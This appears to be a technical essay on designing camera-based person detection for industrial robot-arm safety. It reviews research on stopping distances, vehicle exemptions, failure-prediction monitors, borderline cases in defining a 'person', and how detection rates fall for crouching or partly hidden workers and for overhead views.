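Person stops have existed as research systems for several years. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues, 2022) describes one that used a camera mounted 3.45 metres above a small robot arm and a network trained to find people's heads from above. The arm ran at half speed when someone came within 1,550 mm of its base and stopped when they came within 800 mm. In a 900-frame test video, the system correctly placed 91.5 per cent of the people who were in the stop zone, counted by frame. In most failures, it had not detected the person at all.

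Even with perfect recognition, this system would not have been safe, because its stop zone was too small for the worst case. With its gripper, the arm could reach 663 mm from its base, which left 137 mm to the edge of the zone. A walking person covers that distance in 86 milliseconds. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues concluded that the robot would react in time because the system's reaction time was 28 milliseconds, but the arm needed another 400 milliseconds to stop. They note that the arm never extended fully during its task.

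Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, compared four ways of finding a human body with a colour and depth camera. Body recognition draws a box around the person, body segmentation traces the outline, pose estimation locates joints, and body part segmentation traces each part separately. In their study, a robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other tasks nearby, and it slowed down when the worker came too close.

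| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked during the delay | Average time per work cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body recognition | 370 ms | 592 mm | 24.8 s |
| Body segmentation | 559 ms | 894 mm | 25.6 s |
| Pose estimation | 305 ms | 488 mm | 22.8 s |
| Body part segmentation | 812 ms | 1,299 mm | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | not given | not given | 27.0 s |
| Constant low speed, no sensor | none | none | 35.1 s |

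The two methods that find the whole body cut cycle time by 5 to 8 per cent compared with the laser scanner. The two that locate individual parts cut it by about 15 per cent, because the robot may move faster near some parts than others. For this task, Bricher and Müller set the limit at 200 mm per second near a thigh and 50 near the head. Locating individual parts makes safety depend on finer distinctions, since a system that mistook a head for a thigh would let the robot move at four times the permitted speed.

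They also recorded how often each method gave no position or an implausible one. Body segmentation never failed in the listed tests, but it saved the least time of the four methods. Body recognition failed in 7 per cent of measurements when the subject lifted a box. Pose estimation lost the right upper arm in 31 per cent of measurements of the subject standing 2.5 metres away. Body part segmentation lost the left lower arm in 41 per cent of measurements of the subject sitting 5.5 metres away with arms stretched out.

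All these figures come from one subject, and the cycle times come from a single task repeated ten times per method. The experiment included no vehicles, so it does not measure the benefit of letting them pass. Bricher and Müller describe their work as a feasibility study, not a certified system. For a similar camera system, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a network to recognise an operator and a robot from above. Their University of York guidance, *Monitoring RAS operation*, explicitly advises against using the network as a robot's only safety system.

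### Defining the exceptions

The exemption design avoids most of these dangers, and vehicles are easier to define than humans. Their manufacturers have drawings of them, the factory knows how many it owns, and each one can carry a marker or report its position. If the factory buys a new model, the arm will stop for it until someone adds it to the exemption list.

Factories already use exemptions of this kind. At the entrance to many palletising machines, extra sensors recognise a pallet and suspend the light curtain so that the pallet can pass. Engineers call this muting. Its known weakness is that a person may enter with the pallet.

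The same thing can happen beside the robot arm. Suppose the detector draws a box around each vehicle in the image from a ceiling camera, and the system ignores everything inside the box. A worker riding on a vehicle would be entirely inside its box, so the arm would keep running with a person within reach. A test that counts only classification errors would not reveal this danger, because the detector correctly recognised the vehicle.

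The exemption must therefore cover only the vehicle's known shape, not the whole box. If an empty vehicle is 40 centimetres high and a depth camera detects something on top of it rising to 1.8 metres, the arm can stop. This rule works for a standing rider but is harder to apply to loads. Either every permitted load also needs a known shape, or the arm must stop for loaded vehicles. A tall load could also block the cameras' view of a worker walking behind it.

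A worker leaning against the side of the vehicle is harder to detect. Measured positions are never exact, so the system must ignore a margin around the vehicle's known outline. In Bricher and Müller's experiment, even the most accurate method had errors of 71 to 151 mm, depending on the direction. If the error for vehicles were similar, the margin would have to be about 150 mm. The standard test cylinder for a lower leg has a diameter of 70 mm, so a leg pressed against the vehicle could fall entirely within the margin. The rest of the body would normally extend beyond it, but a hand reaching across the vehicle towards the arm might not.

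The exemption thus applies only to "a vehicle with nobody on it, against it or hidden behind it", so its definition again refers to people. The builder still benefits, because the system needs to recognise people only close to vehicles. A worker anywhere else in the zone stops the arm without being recognised.

Exceptions can also enter a design through its training data. The network in Kim and colleagues' cell at first reported obstacles where there were none, partly because the simulation did not include cables, tubing or motors held by the gripper. The team recorded less than eight minutes of normal operation with nobody present, labelled all of it as unoccupied, and trained the network on these recordings too. This taught the network to ignore the normal contents of the cell without any written list of them. An arm-shaped bundle of tubing in such recordings might teach it to ignore an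 arm, so a builder should list the contents and test whether the network still detects a person's hand next to each item.

### Motion, heat and additional views

The motion detector that Kurzidem and colleagues use as a fallback also reacts to vehicles, so the system needs a rule for combining it with the learned detector. Under a sensible rule, the system would stop the arm for any movement it could not attribute to a recognised vehicle. The fallback would then be an exemption design and have the same difficulty with people on or against vehicles.

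Motion detection also fails when a person keeps still. *A Cost-Effective Thermal Imaging Safety Sensor for Industry 5.0 and Collaborative Robotics* (Barros, Fraga-Lamas and colleagues, 2024) describes a thermal sensor built without machine learning. Its motion method subtracts each image from the previous one and reports movement if at least 5 per cent of the pixels have changed. If fewer have changed, the new image becomes the reference for the next comparison, so a worker who stops moving becomes part of the background almost at once.

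In the production hall, the system could treat a worker as absent because they are still, for example if they kneel to read a label or faint. If a pallet also half hides the worker, the learned detector may miss them for as long as they stay there. One remedy is to keep the arm stopped after unexplained movement until the system has detected someone leaving or a worker has checked the zone and pressed a reset button. This reduces production time, but the arm no longer restarts just because movement has stopped.

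Thermal images can show people who are not moving. Barros and colleagues added a method that divides the thermal image into quarters and reports a person if one quarter is at least 20 per cent above the average of the whole image. It was better at detecting stationary people, but had trouble with someone in the centre, whose heat was spread over all four quarters. The combined system missed people in 17 of the 1,057 images that contained them and raised a false alarm in 16 of the 57 images without people.

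These results should be treated with caution. The combined system was supposed to report a person if either method did, so it could not miss more images than the motion method alone. Yet the paper reports 17 misses for the combined system, and gives the motion method 12 misses in one sentence and none in another. The overall accuracy of 97 per cent is only slightly better than the 95 per cent that an always-on alarm would have scored, because people appeared in 95 per cent of the images. Warm motors and batteries would also make the task harder in a factory than in the research laboratory where the team recorded its images.

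Using several cameras helps most when something blocks the view of one of them. If each of three cameras missed one worker in ten for unrelated reasons, all three would miss only one worker in a thousand. But if the network fails because the worker is lying down, it will probably fail on all three images, and the extra cameras will add little. Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail together, although a pallet can block both light and sound.

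Disagreement between sensors can be useful. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes combining several detection methods on an orchard vehicle. Some recognise pedestrians or high-visibility vests, while others only check whether an object occupies a given volume, a check simple enough to run on a basic microcontroller. If one method detects a person within 4 metres but the vest detector finds no vest, the vehicle can stop, because the person may not be wearing the required vest. For the robot arm, the most important disagreement would be an object that the presence sensor detects but the person detector cannot classify.

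### Predicting when the detector will miss someone

A run-time monitor checks the detector during operation and warns when its output may be wrong. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes one built to predict whether a detector has missed a person in the current image.

The monitor compares two descriptions of the same image, one from the detector's internal layers and one from DINO, a general image network trained on unlabelled pictures. Additional trained layers turn each description into a vector of 64 numbers. The monitor accepts the image if the angle between the two vectors is small and rejects it if the angle is large. The researchers trained these layers on public photographs, marking each one as unsafe if the detector had missed at least one person.

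Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in the test photographs. It found 84.5 per cent of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. The monitor raises this figure by removing images with likely misses, not by improving the detector, and a robot arm would have to stop each time the monitor removed an image. Three established methods for detecting unfamiliar images reached only 65.1 to 65.5 per cent, which suggests that most misses occur in images that look ordinary.

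The gain was smaller when the images differed from the training data. In pictures with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Across all six groups of unusual images, which included cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 per cent for both familiar and new types of image, but its results support that figure only for the familiar ones.

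Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor to reject 5 per cent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. At ten images a second, this would give a false warning every two seconds on average, though in video the warnings would probably come in clusters. Waiting for several warnings in a row would avoid many false stops but delay the necessary ones. The paper does not give the total share of images rejected, which must be higher than 5 per cent if many contain real misses. The team also did not measure the delay from running a second large network.

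The monitor also depends on the definition of a person, because it learned what counts as a miss from the labels on the photographs. If annotators had left out people who were mostly hidden, the monitor would have learned to accept images in which the detector missed them.

### The case against relying on AI

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* accepts AI for navigation and routing but argues that safety must remain separate, because AI can behave unpredictably in unusual situations. The results above support this concern, because the detectors failed most often with particular postures, distances and image types, which are hard to list in advance.

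Law firm Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) warns that an employer cannot credibly avoid responsibility for a hazard by pointing out that the AI system gave no alert. The employer remains responsible for misses it may have no practical way of predicting.

Supporters of AI reply that existing measures fail too. MHW Magazine's *Why AI could be the breakthrough logistics needs for work safety* points out that visiting drivers may not know the site rules and that even trained staff sometimes lose concentration. This is a good argument against relying on signs and training, but a much weaker one against fences and light curtains, which protect visitors whether or not they are paying attention.

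Another reply is that too many false alarms can make a workplace less safe. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Warehouse Safety*, forklift drivers stop reacting to warning systems that sound constantly, so newer systems should interpret what is happening around the vehicle. Similarly, a robot arm's operators may bypass a safety function that keeps interrupting production with false stops.

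Misses and stopping times measured in the builder's own hall are a better basis for the decision than sellers' general claims. Companies that sell camera systems gain if buyers consider simple sensors outdated, and companies that sell simple sensors gain if buyers distrust AI.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the builder states what the AI may do. If a detector can only add stops to those of a conventional sensor, the conventional protection remains in place when the detector misses a person. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* describes this arrangement in a library robot tested in 2026. The robot's camera was not safety-rated, so camera-based collision avoidance was an uncertified extra, and the bumper was one of its safety-rated protective devices. But a detector that can only add stops cannot keep the arm running when a vehicle passes. For that, something must be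 able to cancel a stop, and the objections to AI are strongest when a neural network can do so on its own.

### A procedure for choosing a design

The builder can work through the following steps and stop at the first one that gives an acceptable result.

1. Try to route the vehicles around the arm's reach. If this is possible, use a certified any-object sensor.
2. If vehicles have to cross the zone, count the crossings for a few weeks and calculate the production time lost by stopping for all of them. Include the time the arm needs to restart.
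3. Check whether the arm could slow down instead of stopping. The reduced speed must be low enough for contact with any body part that could be in the way, including the head of someone bending down.
4. If the loss is still too high, exempt the vehicles and keep the any-object sensor for everything else. Identify each vehicle by a marker or its reported position as well as its shape, and limit the exemption to its known outline. With the arm disabled, test people riding on the vehicle, leaning against it, walking behind its load and reaching across it.
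5. If any of these tests fails, add a person detector that can cancel the exemption. The arm then stops if the detector finds a person or if the vehicle's outline does not match.
6. Use a person stop without an any-object sensor only if a miss cannot cause serious injury, or if there is evidence that dangerous misses are rare enough for the required PL.

For the arm in the production hall, the result depends mainly on the vehicle routes. If vehicles can avoid the innermost of the three zones in the Fraunhofer project, an any-object sensor can guard that zone while the person detector slows the arm in the middle one. If the detector missed someone in the middle zone, the sensor would still stop the arm when that person entered the innermost zone. The innermost zone would have to be large enough for the arm to stop from full speed, because the detector would not have slowed it.

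## Writing the definition of a human, borderline cases included

Both the person stop and the exemption design need a written definition of a person. The builder of the robot arm should start from the injury to be prevented, because that determines whom the arm must stop for. A dictionary is a poor place to start, as Delseny and colleagues found. A list of what the detector recognises well is worse, because it leaves out the people the detector misses.

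### From the injury to the observable signs

The builder starts with the risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risks. ISO (2025) issued a revised draft of this standard in October 2025. After the risk assessment, the builder can take six steps.

1. Name the hazard. For the arm, it could read: "The moving arm, or anything in its gripper, strikes a person or traps them against a fixed object." Trapping needs its own mention because even a slow arm can crush a hand against a table.
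2. List the bodies and body parts that the hazard can injure. Go by who could get near the arm, not by who has permission to be there.
3. Calculate the zone and the time in which detection must occur.
4. List the signs of a person that the sensors can observe in that zone.
5. Decide the borderline cases and record a reason for each decision.
6. Choose a default for cases that nobody has decided.

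The third step requires calculating how far from the robot arm the system must detect a person. IEC TS 62998-1 defines a "failure to danger" as the inability to perform the safety function within the stated response time, so a correct detection that comes too late is also a failure. Suppose detection takes 300 milliseconds and the robot arm needs another 400 to stop. At the speeds Kurzidem and colleagues assume, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for arms and legs, a worker walks 1.12 metres in those 0.7 seconds and a reaching hand covers 1.4 metres. The system must therefore respond to any body part that comes within 1.4 metres of the robot arm's reach, plus an allowance for measurement errors. If the robot arm reaches 1 metre, the detection zone has a radius of 2.4 metres before that allowance, and nearly six times the area the robot arm can reach.

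Kurzidem and colleagues assume these speeds only for "human personnel", but a visiting child might run. At 3 metres per second, a runner covers 2.1 metres in the same 0.7 seconds, so a definition that includes visitors requires either a larger zone or some way to stop people running towards the arm.

For the fourth step, *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes a "concept specification". For pedestrians, it may list posture, extent, movement and activity, along with factors that affect perception, such as light, occlusion, clothing and crowding. A separate performance specification gives the detection range, timing and permitted uncertainty. For ceiling cameras, the observable signs might include a head and shoulders seen from above, a single limb, a raised shape in the depth image, and movement.

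If a builder based the definition on these signs instead of the injury, it would exclude everyone who shows up poorly on camera, and the tests would no longer count failures to detect those people as misses.

### Appearance, anatomy, physical properties and exposure

A definition by appearance counts as human whatever a competent observer would take for a person. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry proposes something close to this for tasks that depend on human judgement. For example, software that finds images containing stop signs should do so at least as well as people do. This gives testers a usable benchmark, but a detector can meet it and still miss a worker. In an image from Kurzidem and colleagues' hall, a worker is carrying a box that hides most of their human features from the camera. An observer with only that image might miss the worker too, in which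 case the detector would match human performance and the arm could still hit someone. The definition also wrongly counts a poster of a person, which cannot be injured.

An anatomical definition seems firmer. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* considers the rule that a pedestrian is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing. Anything that fits this rule is very probably a pedestrian, though a mannequin also fits, and the rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind something. The rule also depends on the words "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". A wire-frame model of the body, which software can fit to an image, partly solves this problem, although such models still learn partly from examples. The builder could instead define a person biologically,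 as a living member of the human species. This definition correctly includes the wheelchair user and excludes the mannequin, but a camera cannot observe species.

Defining a human by physical properties is attractive because sensors can measure them directly, but objects can share those properties. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) covers robots that use their internal sensors to judge what they have touched. A robot that identifies humans by softness may mistake a hard part of the body for an object and a soft workpiece for a human. The paper therefore proposes training a separate class for humans. Detection by contact would still come too late for an arm that must not strike anyone. Reflectance and height can be measured at a distance, but a cardboard box can match a worker in both.

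The last option is to define a human by exposure to the hazard. EU machinery law defines an "exposed person" this way, and its definition covers visitors and people with only a limb in the danger zone. The definition leaves out a worker one step outside the zone, even though the machine must already be braking for them. It also does not explain what "person" means. If the builder replaces "person" with "object", the machine will stop for any object.

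The definition can use biology to specify who deserves protection and exposure to specify where they need it, with the exposed area extended by the stopping distance. Appearance and physical properties belong in the list of signs that a person is present.

### Why no list settles every case

Choosing a limit settles some doubts about the word "person." If staff disagree about how far a hand must reach into the zone before it counts, the builder can rule that any part of a hand inside the zone counts. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) make the word "tall" more precise in the same way, by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. Philosophers call such words vague, and a more exact rule can usually remove the vagueness.

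The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a different kind of gap in 1945 and called it open texture. A word may work well for years until an unforeseen case turns up, and nothing in the word's earlier use determines whether it applies. Shapiro and Roberts quote the example of "mother", which caused no trouble while the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once technology had separated these roles, asking which woman was the real mother became pointless. In a production hall, a human outline, a walking gait and a living body used to come together, so a definition could rely on any one of them. A humanoid robot has the outline and the gait but no living body, and nobody can list in advance what the next such case will be.

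*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge, and the builder needs to separate them. If a tarpaulin in the zone has a bulge, everyone agrees on what "person" means, but nobody knows whether a person is underneath. Another sensor might help, but a new definition would not. With a humanoid robot, everyone knows what the object is, but someone has to decide how the system should treat it.

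Requirements engineers have met the same limit. Berry observes that no usable specification picks out all images that contain stop signs and no others. Stop signs have a standard shape and colour, so people must be even harder to specify. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a component to do and what its written requirements state. It describes a complete set of concrete requirements as very hard to formalise in an open environment.

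One response is to collect more cases. In *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, Rahimi (2019) proposed extracting a benchmark for concepts such as "pedestrian" and using it to find gaps in a dataset. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) warn that existing pedestrian datasets may not represent the people a detector will encounter, and look for the attributes most often associated with the concept. Berry doubts that this produces a specification. Rahimi's sample requirement is that the detector shall detect pedestrians on foot, on a scooter and in a wheelchair, and Berry cannot see how this is easier to verify than other high-level requirements. That criticism undervalues the list, since testers who use it will at least know to include wheelchair users. But testers who rely on common attributes will not think to include a mechanic lying on a wheeled board under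 a machine with only their shins in view.

Shapiro and Roberts think that deciding every possible case in advance is hard and not particularly helpful. They also note that classification depends on its purpose, so a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce while a biologist groups them with oranges. A former developer of perception software for self-driving cars applies a similar idea to labels in *Computer vision is badly defined*, on the blog apperceptive. Annotators can argue about whether a single wheel or a drawing counts as a bus, but the important question is whether the label helps the vehicle behave properly. By the same reasoning, the builder may treat a mannequin as a person without believing it is one.

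### Including too much on purpose

A safety definition can be deliberately over-inclusive. It must cover every human, but it may also cover other things if stopping for them does no harm, so the builder doesn't have to find the exact boundary of "human".

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* describes two designs for pedestrian detection. One replaces the question "pedestrian or not?" with "object or not?", which programmers may be able to specify completely. The other keeps the learned detector but adds a rule that any object under 8 feet tall is a pedestrian. The rule applies only when the detector's confidence is low, because applying it to every object would be unrealistic. The system would therefore still miss a crouching worker if the detector confidently classified them as a toolbox.

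Whether over-inclusion is safe depends on the consequences of a false stop. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety case for an emergency braking system for cars. Its requirements default to exclusion, so the pedestrian detector must reject false input that does not resemble its training data. Needless braking on a road is itself dangerous. Berry gives an example with stop signs. A program searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a stop sign, and returns 400, of which 190 are correct. It has found 95 per cent of the signs, but more than half of its results are wrong. That is acceptable if a person checks the results. In a self-driving car, the same error rate would mean many unnecessary stops and a risk of rear-end collisions.

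A robot arm bolted to the floor can normally stop without hurting anyone, so the builder can make stopping the default in borderline cases. Applying the car's requirement to the arm would be a serious mistake, because a worker in an unusual posture may not resemble the training data either.

An over-inclusive definition of a human can leave people unprotected, because even harmless stops can lead staff to bypass the safety function. Taiwo and Ekechi cite an earlier laboratory study of a stop rule that considered a person's sideways position but not their distance. With one participant, the rule produced no misses, but 65 per cent of frames were false positives. Stops on that scale would tempt staff to bypass the function, and an annex to IEC TS 62998-1 lists both bypassing and loss of the function as sources of additional risk.

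How often a borderline case occurs matters as much as what it is. Suppose each false stop lasts 15 seconds. A mannequin carried through the hall once a month causes almost no downtime. But if a polished cabinet reflects people on a nearby walkway and stops the arm 200 times a shift, the downtime is 50 minutes per shift, and somebody will probably tape over a camera to prevent the stops.

Taiwo and Ekechi prefer an explicit safety margin to a rule that discards information, because engineers can adjust the margin and reduce it as position measurements improve. Definitions should be explicit for the same reason. If the definition states that mannequins count as persons, staff can count the stops this causes and review the decision. They have no such decision to review when mannequins trigger stops only because somebody lowered the confidence threshold.

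### Borderline cases for the robot arm

Research datasets can leave some borderline cases undecided. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) asked annotators to find "fake humans" in street scenes, such as posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, and mark them as regions to ignore, where a detection does not count as a mistake. The evaluation also leaves out cyclists, sitting people and people in unusual postures, so a detector could miss every sitting person without lowering its pedestrian score. This is reasonable for comparing pedestrian detectors, but an industrial safety function needs a decision for each case because a robot arm must either stop or keep running.

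| Case | Counts as a person? | Reason | Cost of false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand reaching in | Yes | The arm can crush a hand while the rest of the body is outside the zone | None, the stop is necessary |
| Person inside a vehicle cab | Yes | They can lean or climb out at any moment | High if staffed vehicles pass often; bypass risk |
| Worker behind glass | Yes, unless a fixed screen separates them from the arm | The camera may not show whether there is glass in between | High beside a walkway; bypass risk |
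| Reflection | No, but cover the surface | Nobody is where the image appears, though the real person may be nearby | High; bypass risk |
| Poster | No, but remove it | A picture cannot be injured | Arm may never start; bypass risk |
| Mannequin | Yes | A detector trained to ignore it might ignore a motionless worker | Only an occasional false stop |
| Humanoid robot | Yes | A worker in a full protective suit may look similar | Low for a rare visit; bypass risk if it works in the hall |
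| Unconscious worker | Yes | They cannot move out of the way | None, the stop is necessary |
| Child or visitor | Yes | Injury does not depend on age, training or employment | None, the stop is necessary |
| Wheelchair user | Yes, including the wheelchair | A blow to the chair can injure its user | None, the stop is necessary |
| Person carrying a large box | Yes, including the box | The arm can push the box into the person | None, the stop is necessary |

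People in a forklift cab or behind glass are difficult cases because whether to count them depends on a barrier that the camera may be unable to check. A forklift driver is shielded from the robot arm only while the cab's door and windows are closed. If forklifts with drivers pass often, rerouting them is safer than training the detector to ignore drivers. The system can disregard people behind a fixed screen based on their position in space, but it should not blank out that part of the image, because a worker on the near side of the screen may appear in the same pixels. Glass can also disturb depth measurements, so the builder has to test the system with people on both sides of the screen.

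Changing the hall is a better way to deal with posters and reflections than changing the detector. A network that learns to ignore flat or partial human shapes might also ignore a worker whose head and shoulders show above a crate. Rules about location have a similar weakness. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* mentions a possible rule that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, since a figure there may be a mannequin. The rule fails when an employee climbs in to dress the mannequin. In the production hall, a rule that nobody can be inside a machine housing would fail when a worker goes inside to make a repair.

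Counting mannequins as persons also keeps tests with dummies meaningful, because a detector that learned to ignore dummies would fail those tests no matter how well it detected people.

With humanoid robots, the builder must settle which machines a detection stops. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) put a walking humanoid to work in a conveyor cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guards the open side and triggers a stop whether a human or the robot interrupts it, so the cell needs no definition of either. But a walking humanoid falls over if the system cuts its power, and there is no certified way yet to bring it to a balanced standstill. In the production hall, counting a passing humanoid as a person stops only the fixed arm, and the builder should make sure that the same signal does not also cut the humanoid's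 power. If a humanoid works near the arm every day, the builder can exempt it by its reported position, as with a vehicle, but must then test whether the system still detects people standing against it or behind it.

### A model definition

The definition for the arm in the production hall could read as follows. Its distance and times come from the example above, and the builder would replace them with measured values.

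1. A person is any living human being, whatever their age, size, abilities, posture, clothing, job or permission to be in the hall. Someone who does not move or respond counts as living.
2. The system must report a person within 300 milliseconds after any part of their body enters the detection zone. The zone extends 1.4 metres beyond the reach of the arm and its load, plus the position error.
3. A wheelchair, a walking aid or a carried object counts as part of the person who is using or holding it.
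4. Mannequins, test dummies and humanoid robots count as persons.
5. An approved vehicle with a permitted load does not count as a person, provided that nobody is on it, against it or hidden behind it. Fixed equipment on the layout plan does not count either.
6. Pictures and reflections of people do not count as persons. The operator of the hall removes them or covers the surface, and the developers do not train the detector to ignore them.
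7. The definition assumes that people walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second, that their hands and feet move no faster than 2 metres per second, that visitors have an escort who keeps them from running, and that the arm stops within 400 milliseconds of a report. If an assumption no longer holds, the arm stays at a safe reduced speed or at a standstill until the builder has recalculated the zone.
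8. The arm stops for anything in the zone that the system has not identified as an approved vehicle or fixed equipment. If reviewers cannot agree on a case, it counts as a person in labels and tests until the responsible safety engineer has decided it and recorded the reason.

The first clause is meant to settle arguments about who deserves protection. It is broader than "human personnel", the term in Kurzidem and colleagues' top-level requirement. It cannot serve as a test by itself because a camera cannot check whether something is alive, but testers can measure compliance with the second clause.

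The default covers the mechanic on the wheeled board. The table has no row for this case, and the detector may not recognise a pair of shins, but the arm still stops because the shins are neither an approved vehicle nor fixed equipment. The reviewers can then add the case to the table and the test plan.

This works only if a conventional sensor detects the shins. In a pure person stop, the default has no effect, and the builder has to show that the detector itself can find people from whatever parts of them the cameras capture.

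## Specifying postures and partly hidden bodies

The model definition for the robot arm covers people in any posture and counts them as soon as any part of their body enters the detection zone. But most datasets for person detection show people walking or standing upright, as Kurzidem and colleagues point out, and a detector trained on these datasets may miss someone who is crouching or lying on the floor.

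This weakness arises because training adjusts the network to reduce its total error over all the labelled examples. If 2 per cent of the workers in those examples are kneeling, a network that misses all of them can still find the other 98 per cent, so learning to find kneeling workers barely lowers the total error. The network can also do well by relying on features that upright people share, such as a tall, narrow outline with a head at the top and legs at the bottom. A crouching worker has a wider outline, with the legs folded against the torso and the head sometimes lower than the back.

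Kurzidem and colleagues illustrate the weaknesses they found with two images, one of a person bending down as if to tie a shoe and one of a worker hidden by a carried box. A second camera could show the worker behind the box, but it would still show the other person bent double. They therefore rely on their three cameras for hidden bodies and on their motion detector for unusual postures. They published one miss rate for the whole test set, so their results do not show how much each problem contributed to it.

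### Detection rates by posture

Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of person detection by posture in farming. For *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, they filmed eleven people from a tractor in an orange grove and a pickup truck in an apple orchard, and labelled 76,662 images containing people. Most showed people standing, crouching or walking. A smaller "unusual" group showed people on ladders, and mannequins falling or lying between the rows of trees.

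The table gives the percentage of people that each of four detectors found, averaged over several limits on false detections and several rules for how closely a detector's box had to match the label.

| Detector | Typical posture | Unusual posture | Over 70% visible | 30–70% visible | Under 30% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFC (the team's own) | 62.7 | 41.1 | 67.3 | 47.2 | 16.8 |
| MS-CNN | 59.5 | 19.1 | 60.7 | 40.9 | 7.3 |
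| RPN+BF | 48.8 | 14.0 | 52.1 | 31.8 | 9.9 |
| DetectNet | 10.2 | 0.7 | 10.5 | 6.1 | 0.3 |

MFC and RPN+BF used the same 25 box shapes, including five added for unusual postures, yet MFC found almost three times as many people in those postures. Suitable box shapes were therefore not enough. Pezzementi and colleagues think MFC did better because it learns a separate template for each shape, while a single detector for all postures tends to miss the rare ones.

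The training images also had a large effect on the detection of unusual postures, which made up about one seventeenth of the orange images and one sixth of the apple images. MFC found 13.0 per cent of people in unusual postures when trained only on the orange images and 37.6 per cent when trained only on the apple images, although the two versions did about equally well on typical postures. The setting may explain part of this gap, because apple images probably made up most of the unusual test group. Adding images of city pedestrians to the combined orchard data lowered the detection rate for unusual postures from 41.1 to 38.1 per cent, so more images of upright people did not make up for the missing postures.

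Crouching people are also shorter in the image, and detectors often miss small figures. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) tried to separate the effect of posture from that of size. They work for Gritt Robotics, whose robots operate on solar construction sites. They rendered 200 construction scenes with computer-generated people, first standing and then in postures taken from real images, and kept the places, cameras and light the same. A detector fine-tuned on public construction images found 54.6 per cent of the 968 figures when they were standing, and its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower when the same figures were in the new postures.

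The team then selected 130 people who were clear of the image edges and of most other people. The gap in this group was 29 points. It fell to 18 points when the team shrank the standing figures to the height of the posed ones, so size explained only part of the difference.

The percentages do not apply to real workers. Replacing one set of standing computer-generated figures with another changed the result by about 17 points, as much as posture did. The test also counted a person as found only if the detector's box overlapped the true box closely enough. Some misses may therefore be detections with badly placed boxes, which would still stop a robot arm that reacts to any person in the area.

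Agarwal and colleagues also found one way low postures can disappear from training data. Their software finds people in site images, estimates their joint positions, and discards anyone whose estimates are too uncertain. Of the 3,762 people left, only 84 were kneeling, squatting or bent double. By four checks, people in these postures passed the filter only 26 to 66 per cent as often as everyone else. Nobody has yet confirmed the checks by inspecting the discarded images by hand. The team proposes keeping a correct box for training the person detector even when the joint estimate is poor, but has not tested this.

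### The view from the ceiling

A ceiling camera changes which postures look unusual. Suppose it hangs 4 metres above the floor. A worker standing directly below it appears as a head inside an oval of shoulders, about 50 by 30 centimetres. A worker lying in the same place has the largest outline of any posture, up to 1.8 metres long. A crouching worker can look much like a standing one, only smaller. If crouching lowers the head from 1.8 to 0.9 metres above the floor, its distance from the camera grows from 2.2 to 3.1 metres and it appears about 71 per cent as wide. Away from the centre of the image, standing people seem to lean outwards, so their heads point left on one side and right on the other.

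In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) measured how much this matters in an industrial workspace. A lidar measures distances with laser light and produces a cloud of points. The team mounted one on an overhead crane, 2.94 metres above the floor, and tried detectors trained on driving data. They then retrained the detectors on 29 labelled point clouds showing three people, and tested them on 76 others showing ten different people.

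Before retraining, a detector called SECOND found 52.2 per cent of people within 5 metres horizontally, but only 28.6 per cent of those within 1 metre, where the view differs most from a car's. Retraining raised these figures to 84.7 and 82.8 per cent. Another detector, VoxelNeXt, improved from 48.3 to 96.6 per cent within 1 metre, but still missed 27 per cent of people within 5 metres. Two others found nobody before retraining and fewer than half of the people afterwards.

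The crane study supports retraining for the actual viewpoint, but its test set is small. The test set also has no breakdown by posture, so a detector could reach these figures and still miss most people who kneel.

Even training on images from a ceiling camera may not be enough if that camera was mounted in a different place. Wermuth, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *PMOF*, recorded passengers with a very wide-angle (fisheye) camera on the ceiling of a small rail vehicle. A detector trained on these images found only 21.6 per cent of the people in overhead images of offices. Yet 98.6 per cent of its detections there were correct, so a builder who checked only for false stops would not have noticed the missed people. Training on both vehicle and office images, along with rotated, flipped or otherwise altered copies, raised the share of people found to 92.7 per cent. The vehicle camera was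 mounted at 1.5 metres and those in earlier datasets at 2.5 to 4 metres, so the specification should include mounting height.

Suitable public images are scarce because, as *Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images* (2025) notes, the cameras have to be mounted on a ceiling or a special frame. Wermuth and colleagues labelled passengers as seated, seated on the ground, standing or lying, but reported no detection rates for these groups. Most passengers stayed in their seats.

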